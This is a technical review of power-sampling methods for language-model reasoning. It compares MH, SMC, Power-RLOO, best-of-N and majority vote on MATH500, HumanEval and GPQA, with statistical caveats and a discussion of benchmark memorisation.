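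The two counts of ancestors are easier to reconcile. *Power-SMC* counts the distinct parents at each resampling, about 14 on average, while Talwar and colleagues trace the final population back through the whole run. Every resampling removes more lines of descent, so 14 parents at each step can easily become 6 ancestors by the end.

When the 64 final texts descend from few ancestors, they are far from 64 independent samples, but the one answer drawn from each run may still be representative. Testing this requires repeating the whole run with different random seeds, then with 128 and 256 candidates, to see whether the likelihoods, lengths and final answers change.

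*Power-SMC* measured pass@k on MATH500 using answers from independent runs, and its curve closely followed MH's up to k = 16. The paper treats this as confirmation that the two methods have the same target. But two samplers can have similar scores while missing the target in similar ways. Both methods start with low-temperature text and select openings before generating what follows.

Lookahead estimates have a related weakness, which is that one rollout can dominate the average. Talwar and colleagues argue that the log-probabilities of rollouts several hundred tokens long differ by hundreds, and the estimate of ζ raises each rollout's probability to the power α − 1. At α = 4, a difference of only 10 in log-probability becomes a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. One rollout then supplies almost the entire average, and the sampler roughly picks whichever candidate had the most probable rollout.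 This is a mathematical argument, not a measurement, but it is easy to check by recording the largest rollout's share of each estimate. If that share is usually close to 100%, the sampler is using its eight rollouts for little more than finding the most probable one.

### Whether likelihood responds to alpha

The power distribution produces more likely texts on average as alpha rises, so an accurate sampler's outputs should also become more likely. On one MATH500 question, however, Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC's samples fell in nearly the same narrow band of likelihoods at alpha = 1.5, 2 and 4. One question is limited evidence, and if the samples at each alpha came from a single population, their shared ancestry would make the band narrow anyway.

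A result in Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, turns this into a numerical test. Under the power distribution for a given question,

rate of change of the mean of log p(x) as alpha rises = variance of log p(x).

In the two-token example at alpha = 2, the variance of the log-probability is 0.0505, and raising alpha to 2.1 raises the mean by 0.0050. If the log-probabilities of real answers have a standard deviation of 5 at alpha = 4, their variance is 25, and the mean should rise by about 10 between alpha = 3.8 and alpha = 4.2. A much smaller rise means that the sampler isn't following its target. By the same mathematics, the expected change in accuracy per unit of alpha is the covariance between log p(x) and a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A sampler can pass both tests and still be confined to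 one approach, because the identities also hold within a restricted set of texts.

The test needs each answer's total log-probability, not its average per token, which can give a different impression. Tomihari and Sato ran MH on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got an average log-probability of −0.077 per token, lower than the −0.061 for low-temperature sampling. MH still scored higher, at 71.4% against 68.3%. The difference in likelihood is about one standard deviation across their four seeds, so it may be noise. But MH's better score didn't come from a higher likelihood per token, which makes it harder to explain MH purely as a search for likely text.

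### A reward whose optimum is the power distribution

If affordable samplers don't reach the target, another way to study it is to train a model to produce it directly. Talwar and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. Training adjusts a distribution over texts, q, to maximise

J(q) = (average reward r(x) under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p).

KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log q(x) − log p(x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalises the model for moving away from the base distribution p. Talwar and colleagues use the reward r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x). Substituting it and collecting the terms in log p(x) gives

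J(q) = β × average under q of [α log p(x) − log q(x)].

The definition of the power distribution, π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, means that α log p(x) equals log π_α(x) + log Z. Therefore

J(q) = β × [log Z − KL(q ‖ π_α)].

Z and β don't depend on q, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when q is the power distribution. The program never has to compute Z. Tomihari and Sato use log p(x) as the reward, so alpha equals 1 + 1/β, and β = 1/3 gives alpha = 4.

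The quantity α log p(x) − log q(x) combines a reward for likely text with a reward for variety. Here is its average for the two-token example at alpha = 2:

| Distribution q | Average of 2 log p(x) − log q(x) | KL(q ‖ π_α) |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | −1.049 | 0 |
| Base model | −1.074 | 0.025 |
| Temperature 1/2 | −1.108 | 0.059 |
| Always ab | −1.642 | 0.593 |

A perfect search, which always returns ab, is the furthest of the four from the power distribution.

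### Power-RLOO

Talwar and colleagues call their training method Power-RLOO. RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", a way of judging each answer against the others in its group. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of ten questions, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. The program gives every token a cost of log q − α log p, using the token's probabilities under the trained model and the base model.
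3. For each token, it adds up the costs from that token to the end of the answer and subtracts the average of the same sum over the other 31 answers.
4. Training makes tokens with a below-average total more likely, and the others less likely.

With sampling at temperature 1/α, the untrained model already supplies the low-temperature weights, so a small set of added parameters only has to learn the effect of the lookahead factor. When training starts, the penalty for each token is −log S, which favours tokens that lead to more predictable text. Talwar and colleagues trained for 200 steps at each of α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

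Unlike the samplers, Power-RLOO has a training objective that measures progress towards the target. But the objective contains the unknown log Z, so it can't measure how far the model still is from the target. It also penalises the model only lightly for missing an approach. If the target splits its probability equally between two approaches and the model uses only one, the divergence can be as small as log 2, or 0.69. This is small compared with the divergence that can add up over hundreds of tokens, so Power-RLOO could miss a whole approach, just as a stuck chain can.

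### What the trained models scored

These are Talwar and colleagues' accuracies at alpha = 4:

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 35.9% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 38.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.6% |
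| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | MATH500 | 39.0% | 63.1% | 70.6% | No score |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GPQA Diamond | 28.6% | 31.4% | 31.9% | No score |

Power-RLOO did best on both benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, beating Power-SMC by about eight problems on MATH500 and ten questions on GPQA. With Phi-3.5, it scored 3 points below Power-SMC on MATH500. If Power-RLOO is closer to the target, as Talwar and colleagues believe, being closer didn't help there. They suggest that sharpening needs a model already well suited to the task, but results from two models can't establish that, especially with one random seed for training.

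On the base Qwen2.5-7B model, training collapsed towards overly short answers, so there is no score. Talwar and colleagues argue that Power-SMC avoids this collapse because it fails to converge. The collapse may also explain why Karan and Du's power-sampled answers were slightly longer than ordinary ones. Their sampler probably stopped well short of its target.

Mittal and colleagues independently found the same problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise log p(x), which corresponds to the limit of large alpha. Its MATH500 score fell from 63.5% at the best checkpoint to 19.6% at the last. When they stopped treating the end-of-text token as the end of the text in the likelihood calculation, the best score was 63.1% and the last was 60.0%. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising while the answers got shorter and accuracy eventually fell. This suggests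 that the objective was at fault, rather than the optimisation. They saw similar instability when training towards the power distribution itself at high alpha.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening during generation helps mainly because limited computation stops it before it reaches the optimum. All their models had received instruction training, so such training doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Talwar and colleagues suggest, however, that it can provide the preference for longer answers needed to do so.

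A tester can look for this problem without training anything. The probabilities of all long answers to a question add up to at most 1, so their combined weight, Σ p(x)^α, can't exceed the probability of the most likely one raised to the power α − 1. Suppose the most likely long answer has a log-probability of −40. At α = 4, the long answers then have a combined weight of at most e^(−120), so a single short answer with a log-probability above −30 (a probability above about 10⁻¹³) outweighs them all. If the model gives an immediate stop that much probability and the sampler still returns long answers, it hasn't reached its target. In practice the most likely long answer is unknown, so the tester has to use the most likely one found and allow a generous margin.

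### How far the conclusion reaches

Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling is valuable because it finds likely text, not because it approximates the power distribution. Part of their evidence is that picking the likeliest of several low-temperature samples often scores about as well as Power-SMC.

The doubts about convergence are well founded, even if Power-SMC collapses less severely than the reported figures suggest. The disagreement between Zhou and colleagues' two MH samplers and the problem with short answers both support those doubts. A score from one of these samplers should therefore count as a result for that procedure at its stated settings, unless convergence checks support a broader claim.

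We can be less certain that a faithful sample from the power distribution would do no better. Power-RLOO is an approximation of unknown quality. The study covers three models, one of which has no Power-RLOO score, and two benchmarks. It limits answers to 1,564 tokens, about half of Karan and Du's limit, so it can't show what happens on problems that need long solutions. It also doesn't report benchmark scores for MH or lookahead rollouts, so it can't show how convergence affects their accuracy.

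Training can also help without bringing a model close to the power distribution. Tomihari and Sato trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers to 500 other problems, generated by MH at Karan and Du's settings. This raised the model's MATH500 score under ordinary sampling from 50.8% to 64.3%. The gain shows that MH's output is useful for training, but it doesn't show whether MH had converged.

The samplers' developers don't appear to have published a reply to Talwar and colleagues, but they had already acknowledged some of the difficulties. Karan and Du introduced blocks to avoid poor starting points, and *Power-SMC* traced the uneven weights to differences in uncertainty between candidates. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers that predates the critique, still describes the weighted population as targeting the power distribution. The weights do target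 that distribution, but this doesn't establish how close 64 candidates come to it.

*Score × Decoder* (2026) argues that MH and SMC can both fail with other ways of scoring text, because the scores vary too little compared with the model's own probabilities. The power distribution avoids this problem because its scores are powers of those probabilities. This lets likelihood guide the sampler, but it doesn't help a chain move between distant answers or restore an opening that SMC has discarded.

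## Comparing the score with cheaper methods

A power sampler generates many times more text than it returns, whether or not its samples follow the target distribution. Its score means little without the scores of simpler methods on the same questions.

### Karan and Du's scores

Karan and Du tested three models on four benchmarks. This is their main table, in percent:

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
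|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
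| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

"Base" is the model sampled at temperature 1, and "GRPO" is the same model after reinforcement learning. The AlpacaEval score is a length-adjusted win rate against answers from GPT-4-turbo, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. Power sampling beats GRPO on AlpacaEval with all three models, but with Phi-3.5, plain low-temperature sampling scores slightly higher than both.

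The two Qwen models have identical base scores on both HumanEval and GPQA. Even if the models were equally good, the chance of their scores matching exactly on both benchmarks would be well under 1%. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and Ji and colleagues print the same figures in their own table. Either way, the base scores are a weak basis for estimating the size of the gain.

### How much of the gain comes from the temperature

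With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling raises the MATH500 score by 25.2 points over the base row. Sampling each token at temperature 1/4 already provides 19.4 of those points at no extra cost, and power sampling adds the other 5.8. The same split for all nine reasoning results looks like this, in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Total gain | From low temperature | From power sampling | Standard error of the last gain |
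|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| | HumanEval | 24.4 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 11.1 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| | HumanEval | 29.3 | 19.5 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| | HumanEval | 51.9 | 37.2 | 14.7 | 5.2 |
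| | GPQA Diamond | 9.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

In eight of the nine cases, lowering the temperature accounts for more than 60% of the gain. The exception is Phi-3.5 on GPQA.

This pattern doesn't hold for every model. When Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature raised the score only from 36.2% to 36.6%, while Metropolis-Hastings (MH) power sampling reached 42.4%. On GPQA, the same model scored 43.0% at low temperature and only 34.5% with MH. Qwen2.5-32B also scored higher on GPQA at low temperature (41.4%) than with MH (38.3%). Each model and task therefore needs its own low-temperature baseline, because low temperature can produce nearly all of power sampling's gain, almost none of it, or a higher score than power sampling.

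### Which differences exceed the noise

If a model answers a fraction s of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). This is about 2 points on MATH500, 4 on HumanEval and 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, which gives the last column of the table above.

Power sampling beats low temperature by at least two standard errors, the usual threshold, in three of the nine cases: the two Qwen models on MATH500, one of them only just, and Phi-3.5 on HumanEval. None of the differences on GPQA reaches that threshold. The gain from lowering the temperature reaches it in all six cases on MATH500 and HumanEval.

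This test is too strict when both methods answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. The 5.8-point difference on MATH500 amounts to 29 problems. If the two methods disagreed on 100 problems, the standard error would be 2.0 points instead of 2.8. All nine differences favour power sampling, which is also some evidence of a real advantage.

Repeated runs suggest that the published scores are somewhat high. Guo and colleagues ran the MH sampler eight times with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same prompts and settings as Karan and Du:

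| Benchmark | Published score | Mean of eight runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 72.1% | 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 55.1% | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.9% | 33.9% | 4.1 |

Guo and colleagues describe the original protocol as "single-seed best accuracy". If that means choosing the best of several runs, it would raise the reported GPQA score a lot. The best of eight runs is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.4 points on MATH500 but nearly 6 on GPQA. The GPQA mean in this table is below even the 35.3% that Karan and Du got from a single low-temperature run.

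Two other groups compared both methods on this model in their own setups. On MATH500, MH power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 4.8 points in Zhou and colleagues' runs and by 3.1 points in Tomihari and Sato's. So the advantage is probably real, but closer to 3 to 5 points than to 6.

Averaging more runs reduces only part of the error in a MATH500 score. With a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, averaging a great many runs would lower the standard error from 2.0 points to about 1.7. The remaining error comes from having only 500 problems.

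### The GRPO baseline

Karan and Du trained their GRPO models only on the training problems of the MATH dataset. MATH500 therefore tests those models on the kind of problem they were trained on, while HumanEval and GPQA test whether the training carries over to other kinds of problems.

For the two Qwen models, GRPO scores 3.7 and 3.4 points above power sampling on MATH500 and 3.6 and 6.1 points below it on HumanEval. None of these differences reaches two standard errors. It is equally fair to say that power sampling roughly matches GRPO here or that it is a few points behind on mathematics. GRPO's 78.5% on MATH500 would be 392.5 problems out of 500, so it can't come from a single pass over the benchmark, and the methods may not have had the same number of runs.

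On code, sampling does about as well as, or slightly better than, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. This doesn't show that sampling beats reinforcement learning on code, because someone who wanted a better programming model would train it on programming problems.

The mathematics training raised the Qwen models' HumanEval scores from 32.9% to 53.7% and 56.1%, about as much as lowering the temperature did. Competition mathematics is unlikely to have taught them much Python. It's more plausible that the models could already write the programs, and that sampling at temperature 1 spoiled many of them with a stray token or a formatting error.

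Phi-3.5 is a poor test of GRPO. Karan and Du chose settings that avoided unstable training, but the trained model gained only 0.6 points on MATH500, and its HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%. In one example, the task is to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, but the trained model's program looks for the prefix written twice. Power sampling's largest advantage in the paper, 59.8 points over GRPO on HumanEval, is therefore over a model that training had made worse at that benchmark. Sampling the base model at low temperature is enough to beat the trained model there by 45.1 points.

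The comparison looks different with the GRPO model that DeepSeek itself released, which outscored MH power sampling from DeepSeek-Math-7B on both mathematics and code. Ji and colleagues report 49.2% on MATH500 and 52.4% on HumanEval for the GRPO model, compared with 42.4% and 47.0% for MH power sampling. Their own lookahead sampler came closer, with 46.4% and 48.7%.

### Best-of-N by likelihood

If power sampling works by finding likely text, best-of-N by likelihood is a much simpler way to do the same thing. It generates N answers independently and returns the one with the highest probability under the base model. Like power sampling, it needs no training and no checker.

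In their theory, Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards answers with a high "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. The simplest self-reward is log p(x), the log-probability of the whole answer, which is highest for the most likely text. Sharpening helps if the self-reward tends to be higher for correct answers and if high-scoring answers are hard to generate but easy to recognise, as a model's most likely texts can be.

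Best-of-N finds the most likely text if N is large enough. The N required depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the probability the base model gives to the best answers. By the pass@k formula, ten samples have about a 97% chance of including a text of probability 0.3, while a text of probability one in a million requires about 3.6 million samples for the same chance.

They also study moving this computation into training. Fine-tuning a model on the winners of Best-of-N works if coverage is good, and the number of samples it needs matches their worst-case lower bound. A variant that adjusts the number of samples as it goes can use fewer than that bound. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new answers can work with less coverage.

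Coverage is also the best argument for power sampling over Best-of-N. Suppose an answer depends on four decisions and the model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. All four are right in 0.16% of independent samples, so 16 samples include a fully correct answer only 2.5% of the time. A sampler that can keep the correct decisions and retry the rest needs about five attempts at each, or 20 in total. But the sampler will reliably keep a correct decision only if it makes the text noticeably more likely.

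Best-of-N also has a different target from power sampling, because its chance of returning the most likely text approaches 100% as N grows. In the two-token example, best-of-four already returns ab 90% of the time, compared with 55% under the power distribution at alpha = 2.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that the best of 50 samples was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which is a harder baseline to beat than sampling at temperature 1.

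Anyone using Best-of-N has to choose between ranking answers by total log-probability and by the average per token. Suppose one answer has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.10, and another has 600 tokens with an average of −0.07. Their totals are −30 and −42, so the total selects the first answer and the average selects the second. The total matches the power distribution and has the same bias toward short texts. The average removes that bias, but it can favor an answer that repeats itself.

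### Best-of-N against Power-SMC

Talwar and colleagues compared several versions of Best-of-N with Power-SMC, the sampler that grows many weighted candidates in parallel. Their ordinary Best-of-N picks from 16 answers sampled at temperature 1/4. A second version, Best-of-N with resampling, stops every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them to make 16 again. The scores are in percent:

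| Model | Benchmark | Low temperature | Best-of-N, total | Best-of-N, average | Best-of-N with resampling | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| | GPQA | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| | GPQA | 35.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 35.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
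| | GPQA | 29.4 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 28.0 |

Ordinary Best-of-N with the average matches Power-SMC on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and is slightly ahead on GPQA for all three models. The GPQA results are weak support for either method, though, because all three leads are below one point and Power-SMC is within 1.5 points of low-temperature sampling on all three models.

On MATH500, Power-SMC beats Best-of-N by 3.4 points with the base Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.8 points with Phi-3.5. Best-of-N achieves 55% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling with Qwen2.5-7B and 43% with Phi-3.5. Talwar and colleagues' conclusion that Best-of-N "matches or exceeds sharpening" is therefore too strong for these two models. Qwen2.5-7B is the only true base model in the comparison, so its result is the most relevant to Karan and Du's claim.

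Adding resampling closes most of the gap on MATH500, leaving 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Phi-3.5. This version grows a population of partial answers and copies the strongest, as Power-SMC does but with a cruder selection rule, so the answers are no longer independent. The small remaining gap suggests that, on mathematics, choosing between partial answers helps but the exact weights in Power-SMC matter little. On GPQA, the same rule scores below low-temperature sampling with every model, possibly because it narrows the population to one line of argument too early.

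The choice of score matters as much as the choice of method. With the base model on MATH500, ranking answers by the total gives 62.6%, slightly worse than not ranking at all, while ranking by the average gives 67.2%. This gap fits the preference for short answers that Talwar and colleagues saw when they trained the same model towards the power distribution.

### Why the base scores disagree

Talwar and colleagues report a base score of 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Karan and Du report 49.8%. The difference is 54 problems, or about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

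The two setups differ in several ways. Talwar and colleagues allowed 1,564 tokens per answer instead of 3,072. They also turned off top-p sampling, top-k sampling and any repetition penalty to sample from the model's unaltered distribution. Prompts and answer parsers can differ too.

The low-temperature scores are nearly identical, at 63.1% and 62.8%, which helps narrow down the cause. A stricter parser or a worse prompt should lower scores at both temperatures. The cause is more likely something that affects scores at temperature 1 but hardly at all at 1/4, as the filters would. Top-k sampling removes the long tail of unlikely tokens, which low temperature already suppresses. Some widely used inference software keeps only the 50 most likely tokens by default, so a "base" score can include a filter that nobody deliberately set. The length limit may also contribute, if answers at temperature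 1 ramble and get cut off more often.

The apparent gain depends heavily on the base score. Power-SMC in Talwar and colleagues' setup and MH in Karan and Du's both reach 70.6%. These scores are 31.6 and 20.8 points above the base scores, respectively, and 7.5 and 7.8 points above low-temperature sampling. The gain over low temperature is therefore the better one to quote.

The prompt can matter just as much. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with and without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The template sharply lowered the base models' MATH500 scores because these models had not been trained on such dialogues. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored highest with greedy decoding and no template, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought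 the model back to that level. Karan and Du gave the Qwen models plain text, so the template isn't a problem in their results, but their table has no row for greedy decoding.

### A comparison at equal cost

Karan and Du also leave out majority vote, which samples several answers and returns the most common final result. It needs no checker either, and it ignores differences in wording, so a correct result can win even when every solution reaches it differently. Ji and colleagues tested it with 16 samples, alongside Best-of-N with 32:

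| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best-of-32 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| | Majority of 16 | 78.9% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| | MH power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-32 | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| | Majority of 16 | 67.0% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| | MH power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Best-of-32 | 42.0% | 43.3% | 33.8% |
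| | Majority of 16 | 46.2% | 47.0% | 33.3% |
| | MH power sampling | 42.4% | 47.0% | 34.5% |

Sixteen answers take about as many tokens as one MH answer at the published settings, so the two methods use roughly equal compute. The vote wins four times, ties once and loses four times. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its 78.9% is even slightly above the 78.5% for GRPO. The HumanEval results are harder to interpret because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting needs a rule for when programs count as the same answer.

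Ji and colleagues' lookahead sampler beat the vote in eight of the nine cases, but it uses 64 rollouts for every choice. A fair comparison would have used a vote among far more than 16 answers.

Best-of-32 scored below MH in all nine cases despite using about twice as many tokens. Talwar and colleagues' results were more favourable to Best-of-N, and the selection rule may partly explain the difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Best-of-32 scored 65.0%, which is between Talwar and colleagues' scores for selecting by the total and by the average.

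The next table shows how many independent answers would use up each sampler's token budget on MATH500. The figures for Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, the MH variant that skips predictable blocks, come from Guo and colleagues and use one of their recommended thresholds.

| Sampler | Tokens generated per token of the answer | Independent answers for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| MH at the published settings | 14.5 | 14 |
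| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, local | 26 | 26 |
| Power-SMC with 64 candidates | 64 | 64 |
| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, global | 84 | 84 |

A fair test of a power sampler would include these baselines:

- Greedy decoding, which takes one run.
- Temperature sampling at several temperatures, such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with the best one chosen on separate problems. The usual 1/4 comes from alpha = 4, and nobody picked it to make the baseline strong.
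- Best-of-N by likelihood at the sampler's token budget, once with the total and once with the average.
- A majority vote at the same budget, wherever final answers can be matched.
- For any claim about reinforcement learning, a trained model that improves on its starting point in the subject under test.

Every method needs the same prompt, length limit, stopping rule and answer parser. Base models may give a correct answer and then continue with an invented question. If the parser reads the last answer in the text, a method that stops earlier gains an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

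The tester should run each method that involves chance with several seeds and report the mean and the spread. With eight runs, the error from run-to-run variation falls to about 0.4 points for MH on MATH500, but only to about 1.5 on GPQA. The tester should also save every answer to compare methods question by question.

Comparing the methods at equal token counts favors MH, because it ignores the time saved by generating independent answers in parallel. The steps of an MH chain have to run one after another. If response time matters, comparing the methods at equal response time makes more sense.

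### Test problems the model has already seen

MATH500 has a further problem when the model is Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of each test problem and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word. This table shows how often it did when the model saw the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
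| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when given only the first 40% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 39.2% of the time. Some endings are easy to guess, but the result for Llama suggests that guessing explains only a few percent. The drop to zero on problems published after the Qwen2.5 models is also what you would expect if the older problems were in the training data.

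Given 60% of a MATH500 problem, the same model also produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is only indirect evidence that it had memorised the solutions, because a model that can complete the question from memory might then solve it in the ordinary way. The evidence that it had memorised the questions is strong.

Wu and colleagues looked into this because of a strange result in reinforcement learning. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, or for agreeing with a common wrong answer, still raised its MATH500 score noticeably. The same training barely helped Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that the misleading rewards had helped it retrieve memorised material. Long arithmetic expressions are quite unlike competition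 problems, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out other explanations. The MATH500 results do show that a method can raise this model's score without any information about which answers are right, and power sampling also works without that information.

Power sampling could benefit from memorised text more than most methods, because a memorised solution is very predictable once it has begun. Suppose the model has memorised a 300-token solution and, once it has started, gives each token a probability of 0.99. The whole solution then has a probability of about 0.05, while a fresh derivation of the same length, at 0.9 per token, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if the model starts the memorised solution only once in a thousand attempts, that solution is still more than a billion times as likely as the fresh one. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 increases that ratio to more than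 10³⁶.

The first token of a memorised solution is an almost perfect example of what Karan and Du call a positive pivotal token, so the power distribution can favour it where low-temperature sampling would usually miss it. Best-of-N by likelihood would also select the solution if one of its samples contained it.

If this happens, the higher score reflects recall that default decoding missed. Nobody appears to have measured how much of power sampling's gain on MATH500 comes from recall. The gain isn't confined to Qwen, since Ji and colleagues also found an advantage of 5.8 points over low-temperature sampling with DeepSeek-Math-7B. This is only partly reassuring, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021 and other developers may have trained on them too.

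A tester can check this directly by splitting the benchmark into the 273 problems whose endings Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce and the remaining 227. If power sampling beats low-temperature sampling only in the first group, the gain probably comes from memory. This test needs several seeds, because the difference in the smaller group would have a standard error of about 4 points in a single run. Running the same methods on problems published after the model's release avoids memorization altogether.

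## Combining several sharpened answers by vote

Someone with a large compute budget could combine power sampling with majority voting, its equal-compute alternative, by drawing several power samples and returning the most common answer. The vote can be less accurate than one over ordinary samples even when each power sample is correct more often, because sharpening can make the correct answer more common while making one wrong answer even more common.

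### How sharpening can reverse a vote

Suppose a model can respond to a question in 52 ways. Three of them reach the correct answer by different reasoning, with probability 0.12 each. One reaches a wrong answer with probability 0.16. The other 48 have probability 0.01 each, and each reaches a different wrong answer. The power distribution then gives these shares:

| Final answer | alpha = 1 | alpha = 2 | alpha = 4 | alpha = 8 |
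|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 36% | 59% | 49% | 23% |
| Strongest wrong answer | 16% | 35% | 51% | 77% |
| The other 48 wrong answers together | 48% | 7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

At alpha = 4, a single power sample is correct 49% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary sample, but the most common answer is now wrong. If ties are broken at random, a vote over eight ordinary samples is right 74% of the time, and a vote over eight power samples only 47%. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% with ordinary samples and zero with power samples.

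The correct answer wins the ordinary vote because its three paths add up to 0.36. But the power distribution sharpens each path separately, as it does with different wordings of an answer. Each correct path is less likely than the wrong one, so a high enough alpha makes the wrong answer win. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, call this problem "coverage mismatch". In this example the correct answer leads until alpha reaches about 3.8, and at alpha = 2 its lead is larger than under ordinary sampling.

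Sharpening the answers instead of the paths would avoid this. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) proposes adding up the probabilities of all the paths to each answer, then raising each total to a power, alpha. Here that would raise the correct answer's probability from 36% to 96% at alpha = 4. As alpha grows, the method approaches a majority vote over very many samples.

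### Nine tests with eight samples

Yang and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, LiveAoPSBench has 498 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and PHYSICS has 503 university-level questions. For each problem they drew eight ordinary answers and combined them in several ways. The last column is their proposed repair. Scores are in percent:

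| Benchmark | Model | One answer | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote, alpha = 4 | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
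| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
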